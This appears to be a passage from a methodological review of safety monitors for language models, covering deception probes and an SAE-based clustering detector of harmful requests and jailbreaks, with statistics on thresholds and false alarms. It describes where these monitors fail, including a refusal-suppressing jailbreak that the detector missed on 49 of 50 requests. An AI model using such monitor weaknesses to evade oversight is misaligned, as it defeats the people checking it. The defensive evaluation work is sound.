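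The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, is hard to attribute to luck. Natarajan and colleagues also chose the best probe on half of each dataset and ranked all 16 probes on the other half. The chosen probe ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Some of the specialisation is therefore real, but the average AUROC on the held-out halves would be a fairer estimate than 0.797.

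The choice of layer can also come from earlier work. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trains on one deception dataset and tests on three others, but it uses layer 15 because that layer had transferred best in a previous study. If that study used some of the same datasets, they influenced the choice of layer. Fomin also chose the layers for his comparison of four models by their accuracy on the left-out datasets. This mattered little for Llama, because its two best candidate layers differed by only half a percentage point in accuracy.

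The solution is to reserve some sources for the final test and use others to choose between probes. With few sources, a researcher can use nested cross-validation with each dataset as a fold, which takes 2,737 runs for 17 datasets and ten settings.

The number of sources also limits the precision of the result. Fomin's average accuracy over the 17 left-out datasets was 80.6%, with individual results from 43% to nearly 100%. If we treat the datasets as a random sample of possible sources, the standard error is about 4 percentage points. It would be about 0.1 points if we treated the 105,000 prompts as independent. Collecting more prompts from the same 17 sources would hardly reduce the 4-point error.

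## A clustering-based safety detector examined from data split to alarm threshold

The deception probes did poorly on kinds of deception missing from their training data. One response is to train without any unsafe examples. Chen and colleagues at ETH Zürich built a detector that learns what safe inputs look like and flags whatever looks different, so in principle it could catch an attack nobody has seen before. Their paper describes the method in enough detail to check most of its steps against the safeguards covered so far.

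### How the detector scores an input

The safe data for each language model are about 206,000 examples. They include maths problems, programming tasks and general questions, as well as the harmless parts of three safety benchmarks. The model responds to each example, and Chen and colleagues record the activation at the last token of the response. They then build the detector as follows:

1. Train an SAE with 16,384 latents on the safe activations.
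2. Encode the activations and run k-means on the latents, with 50 to 200 clusters depending on the model.
3. List the latents that are active on the most safe examples. This list is the mask. It contains 25 to 400 latents and is the same for every cluster.

To score a new input *x*, the detector finds the nearest centroid μ_c, using all the latents. It then adds up the differences between the input and that centroid over the latents in the mask *M*:

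$$s(x) = \sum_{j \in M} \lvert z_j(x) - \mu_{c,j} \rvert$$

If the mask has three latents, with values of 2, 0.5 and 1 at the centroid and 5, 0.5 and 0 for the new input, the score is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. The detector flags the input if its score is above a threshold.

A second version learns a separate mask for each cluster and uses the SAE's reconstruction error as the score. On four of the six models, it also adjusts the SAE slightly for each cluster.

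### Results on six models

Chen and colleagues tested three kinds of unsafe data: harmful requests, toxic language, and jailbreaks from eight attack algorithms. The table gives averages over all three for the k-means detector and for a linear probe trained on labeled unsafe examples. Recall is measured at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Detector AUROC | Probe recall | Detector recall |
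|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.993 | 0.914 | 96% | 68% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.972 | 0.937 | 91% | 46% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.993 | 0.915 | 96% | 43% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.990 | 0.900 | 95% | 54% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.983 | 0.856 | 94% | 26% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.982 | 0.762 | 88% | 29% |

The detector looks much closer to the probe on AUROC than on recall. On LLaMA3, its AUROC is only 0.035 lower, but it misses more than half of the unsafe inputs, while the probe misses about a tenth.

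Chen and colleagues report an AUROC gap of roughly 0.04 to 0.08 between the probe and the best of seven unsupervised methods for each of the five larger models. The gap for the k-means detector alone ranges from 0.035 to 0.127.

The probe had the advantage of training on examples labeled unsafe, so a gap between it and the detector is unsurprising. The argument for the detector is that it might do better on an unfamiliar kind of harm. Testing that would require leaving one kind of harm out of the probe's training data, which this comparison doesn't do.

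A simple baseline, a single Gaussian distribution fitted to the raw activations with no SAE or clusters, did nearly as well as the k-means detector. Its average AUROC on the five larger models was 0.893, compared with 0.904 for the detector. Chen and colleagues attribute their results to local sparsity, meaning that similar inputs activate a small, shared set of latents. But giving each cluster a mask of its own most frequent latents lowered the average to 0.790, when local sparsity might be expected to make such masks helpful. The learned masks did better, at 0.909. The results therefore show that safe activations have a shape that a detector can learn, but they are weaker evidence that clusters are the right way to describe it.

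### How the settings were chosen

Chen and colleagues used a rule of thumb to pick one middle-to-late layer per model and did not tune the choice on AUROC. A later comparison of layers makes this believable, because their layer for Gemma scored 0.828 on jailbreaks, while layer 12 would have scored 0.963.

Chen and colleagues also treated the unmasked detector fairly by trying six cluster counts for it and using the best, instead of reusing the count that suited the masked detector. The mask raised AUROC by 0.119 on GPT-oss and 0.090 on Gemma, and changed it by at most 0.014 on the other models. If they had used the masked detector's 50 clusters for both versions, the apparent gain on GPT-oss would have been 0.148. The choice of SAE may still favour the mask. They trained three SAEs for GPT-oss and gave the masked detector the one with which it scored best, but they don't report the unmasked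 detector's results with the other two.

The choice of cluster count and mask size is a bigger concern. The paper states that "selection is performed by AUROC", which requires unsafe examples, so unsafe data did influence the detector. It describes a split of the safe data into 80% for fitting and 20% for testing, but no third dataset for choosing settings, so the test data probably helped to choose them. Nested selection would have kept the data used to choose settings separate from the test data.

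Luck in the selection can't have raised the scores much. The test set had about 41,000 safe inputs and 314,000 unsafe ones, and the main search covered only 15 combinations of cluster count and mask size. If the inputs are independent, picking the best combination would inflate the AUROC by only a few thousandths.

More seriously, the chosen settings suit these three kinds of harm and may not suit others. On Ministral, AUROC was 0.914 with 50 clusters but only about 0.77 with 25 or 100, and the average over six cluster counts was 0.81. On Qwen3 with 100 clusters, AUROC was 0.915 with a mask of 200 latents but 0.38, worse than guessing, with a mask of 50. Someone who really has no unsafe examples can't tell which settings will work, and should expect lower scores than those in the table.

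The comparison of layers also suggests that tuning matters. On LLaMA3, AUROC on jailbreaks was 0.956 at layer 25, the chosen layer, but 0.799 at layer 24 and 0.785 at layer 28. Chen and colleagues selected the cluster count and mask size for layer 25 and kept them for the other layers. This probably explains much of the difference, since neighbouring layers usually represent similar things.

### The SAE and the random seeds

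Chen and colleagues fitted the clusters and the mask on the 80% of safe data reserved for fitting. The SAE seems to be an exception, because they describe its training data as the same pool of about 206,000 activations, which is the pool's size before the split. If the SAE trained on the safe test inputs, it will reconstruct them better than new ones, and the measured false-positive rate will be too low, as it is when held-out prompts are included in the clustering. This would affect the second version of the detector most, because its score is the reconstruction error.

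The effect may be small with so many examples, and it would be easy to check because training an SAE took less than five minutes. The paper's mathematical guarantee assumes an SAE fitted on separate safe data. Chen and colleagues note that fitting an SAE on the same data and then freezing it does not meet this condition.

The paper gives each AUROC with a standard deviation over five random seeds. This measures how much the result depends on the random start, but not how much it would change with other inputs. For the k-means detector, the standard deviation is 0.000 on all six models, which is surprising because different starts usually give different clusters.

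The software may explain this. Chen and colleagues used the default k-means settings of Faiss, a library for comparing and clustering large sets of vectors. With these settings, k-means always starts from seed 1234, so the five runs may have been identical. It also uses at most 256 examples per cluster, so with 50 clusters it uses at most 12,800 of the roughly 165,000 examples available for fitting.

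Even a correct standard deviation over seeds would omit the main uncertainty, which is how results vary across attack algorithms. The jailbreaks come from only eight algorithms, and a ninth could give quite different results. Reporting the AUROC for each algorithm separately would show how much it varies among the eight.

### Harmless inputs of a new kind

A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs may also flag harmless ones. Chen and colleagues tested this with two datasets that were not in the safe training data. HellaSwag contains 10,042 questions about how an everyday situation continues, and HH-RLHF-helpful contains 43,835 ordinary requests for help. When they added both to the safe test inputs, the k-means detector's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model. The lowest score is far worse than random guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5.

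The size of the fall depends on the share of safe inputs that come from new datasets, which is more than half in this test. The false-positive rate on the two new datasets alone doesn't depend on that share. At the threshold that flags 5% of familiar safe inputs, the detector flagged between 12% and 92% of the new ones.

### Calibrating each cluster

The detector uses one threshold for all clusters, although typical distances vary widely between them. On LLaMA3, 98 clusters contain at least ten safe inputs. The threshold that flags 5% of safe inputs overall flags none in 71 of these clusters and more than half in seven others.

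Suppose safe inputs score up to 20 in cluster A and up to 100 in cluster B, and the threshold is 90. The detector misses an unsafe input in cluster A with a score of 60, even though it is three times as far from the centroid as any safe input there. It also flags a safe input in cluster B with a score of 95.

To correct this, Chen and colleagues rescale the scores within each cluster:

$$g(x) = a_c\, s(x) + b_c$$

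In the example, *a* = 0.1 and *b* = −4 in cluster A turn scores of 20 and 60 into −2 and 2. In cluster B, *a* = 0.05 and *b* = −6 turn scores of 100 and 160 into −1 and 2. A single threshold of 0 then works for both clusters. Each cluster needs its own *a* and *b*, because rescaling every score the same way would leave the ranking unchanged.

Chen and colleagues fit *a* and *b* by logistic regression on labelled examples. They use 1% of the unsafe inputs (about 3,100), 1% of the new harmless ones (about 540) and half of the familiar safe ones. Clusters with few labelled examples stay close to the values fitted to all the examples together. The remaining inputs form the test set, which gives these results for the k-means detector:

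| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | False positives on new data before | False positives on new data after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.522 | 0.973 | 73% | 1.2% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.712 | 0.978 | 16% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.386 | 0.985 | 83% | 0.3% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.750 | 0.969 | 12% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.454 | 0.962 | 62% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.265 | 0.986 | 92% | 0.2% |

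The second version of the detector reached 0.976 to 0.990 after calibration.

The recall figures from this test are hard to reconcile with the main results. Before calibration, the detector on Qwen3 caught 0.0% of unsafe inputs at the threshold that flags 5% of familiar safe ones, compared with 43% in the main results. The new datasets can't explain the gap, because they affect neither that threshold nor the scores of unsafe inputs. The main results weight the three kinds of harm equally, while this test appears to pool them, so a large category with low recall could lower the figure. It could lower it to 0.0% only if the other two categories had fewer than 600 examples each, which is unlikely. Some other difference between the two tests may account for part of the improvement after calibration.

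### What a third dataset would show

The calibrated detector was tested on the same two harmless datasets that supplied the calibration examples, so it may have learned only which clusters those datasets fall into. On every model, one to three clusters contain half of the new harmless inputs, and two to nine others contain half of the unsafe ones. On LLaMA3, a single cluster has 60,372 unsafe inputs and 510 safe ones. Calibration can therefore succeed by lowering scores in a few clusters and raising them in a few others. This would explain why about ten labelled unsafe examples and even fewer harmless ones were enough to raise AUROC to between 0.730 and 0.892.

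A third harmless dataset, left out of both training and calibration, would show whether the improvement generalizes. If the false-positive rate on it stayed below about 5%, calibration would have made the detector less likely to flag unfamiliar inputs. If the rate were as high as before calibration, users would need new labels for each new kind of harmless input. The worst case would be a dataset whose inputs fall into the clusters where calibration raised the scores. Chen and colleagues could run a first version of this test on their existing data by calibrating on HellaSwag and testing on HH-RLHF-helpful, then swapping the two.

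The same applies to unsafe inputs. Calibration uses examples of all three kinds of harm in the test, so the calibrated results don't show how well the detector handles a new kind. Comparing the detector with a plain probe trained on the same 3,100 unsafe examples and the safe ones would also show whether clustering detects unsafe inputs better than an ordinary classifier given the same labels.

### Setting a threshold from safe scores

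A distance of 60 has no meaning until we know how often safe inputs score that high. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, turn such scores into p-values by using *n* safe inputs that played no part in training:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n + 1}$$

If four of 999 safe inputs score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. Flagging every input with p ≤ 0.05 gives a false-positive rate of at most 5% on average, however the detector works, as long as new safe inputs come from the same source as these 999.

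An alarm then means the input is unlike the safe sample, not that it is harmful. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes such an alarm as rejecting the hypothesis that the input is exchangeable with the calibration data. Rejecting a harmless HellaSwag question can be correct in this sense.

The 5% is also an average over many possible calibration sets, while each user has only one. Suppose each user has 999 safe inputs and the detector flags anything that scores higher than all of them. The average false-positive rate is 0.1%, but about one user in seven will have a rate above 0.2%, because none of that user's 999 inputs happened to score very high. Bates and colleagues also offer stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of users, such as 95%, but the detector then misses more outliers.

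Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, address the same problem for classifiers trained with labels. For each of 1,000 simulated datasets, they set the threshold so that at most 5% of the safe examples were above it. The true false-positive rate was still above 5% in about half of them, and cross-validation didn't help.

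Their solution is to leave a margin. If the true false-alarm rate were exactly α, the number of safe inputs above the threshold would follow a binomial distribution. The researcher allows the largest number for which the probability of seeing that many or fewer is at most 5%. With 1,000 safe inputs and α = 5%, that number is 38 instead of 50.

For a low limit, even zero may not be low enough. If the true rate is α, the chance that *n* independent safe inputs produce no alarm is (1 − α)ⁿ. For this to be at most 5%,

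$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - \alpha)}$$

With α = 0.1%, *n* is 2,995, so a researcher needs about 3,000 safe inputs with no alarms to claim a false-positive rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. With one alarm, the requirement rises to about 4,700 inputs, and with ten alarms it rises to about 17,000.

If an event never occurs in *n* independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. For a detector that raises no false alarms on 3,000 independent safe prompts, the limit is 0.1%. If those prompts come from 50 templates and count as only 50 observations, the limit is 6%.

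Chen and colleagues took recall at 5% false positives directly from the test results, without setting a threshold on separate data. This is acceptable for comparing methods but doesn't provide a threshold for actual use. In an appendix, they propose setting the threshold on separate safe inputs and prove an upper limit on the resulting false positive rate. With 10,000 safe inputs and 95% confidence, that limit is 1.4 percentage points above the target, which is tolerable for a target of 5% but useless for 0.1%. With the same number of inputs and the same confidence, the method of Tong and colleagues can guarantee a rate of at most 0.1% if no more than four inputs score above the threshold.

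### How many alarms are correct

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common unsafe inputs are. If π is the share of inputs that are unsafe, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, it is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}$$

Suppose one in 1,000 of a million inputs is unsafe. A detector with 90% recall catches 900 of the 1,000 unsafe inputs. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it also flags 49,950 safe ones, so only 900 of its 50,850 alarms, or 1.8%, are correct. The table shows how the share of correct alarms changes with the false-positive rate if recall stays at 90%. The last column gives the number of safe inputs that would have to be tested without a single alarm to support each rate with 95% confidence.

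| False-positive rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Safe inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 1.8% | 59 |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.3% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 47% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% | 29,956 |

Recall falls as the threshold rises. Chen and colleagues don't report recall at a 0.1% false positive rate, although their 41,000 safe test inputs would be enough to estimate it.

When unsafe inputs are very rare, a single false positive in testing can greatly change the estimated share of alarms that are correct. *The First Positive* (2022) gives an example in which one case in 250,000 is positive and a test has produced no false positives in 13,000 cases. If the true false-positive rate is zero, every alarm is correct. If it is 1 in 13,000, only 4.9% are. Also lowering the recall from 100% to 90% reduces that share only slightly, to 4.5%. By the rule of three, the data can't rule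 out a false-positive rate of 3 in 13,000, at which 1.7% of alarms would be correct.

Another approach is to directly limit the share of alarms that are false. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg method does this, on average over calibration sets, when applied to their p-values for a batch of inputs. If the detector is to flag about 1,000 of a million inputs and at most 10% of the alarms may be false, the cut-off is p = 0.0001. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so the calibration set needs at least about 10,000 safe inputs.

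A high false-positive rate matters less if a stronger classifier checks the alarms before a person sees them. In the example with a 5% rate, the stronger classifier would run on about 51,000 inputs instead of a million. But it couldn't catch unsafe inputs that the first detector missed.

Chen and colleagues attacked LLaMA3 with text optimised to stop the model from refusing. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests, and the detector flagged none. They conclude that the detector may not withstand attackers who adapt to it, and they claim only that it can detect other kinds of new attacks. But they did not optimise the text to evade the detector, so this attack is also an example of the unfamiliar unsafe input that the detector is meant to catch. By the rule of three, the detector's true recall on such attacks is probably below 6%, compared with an average of 46% on the three kinds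 of harm used to choose its settings.
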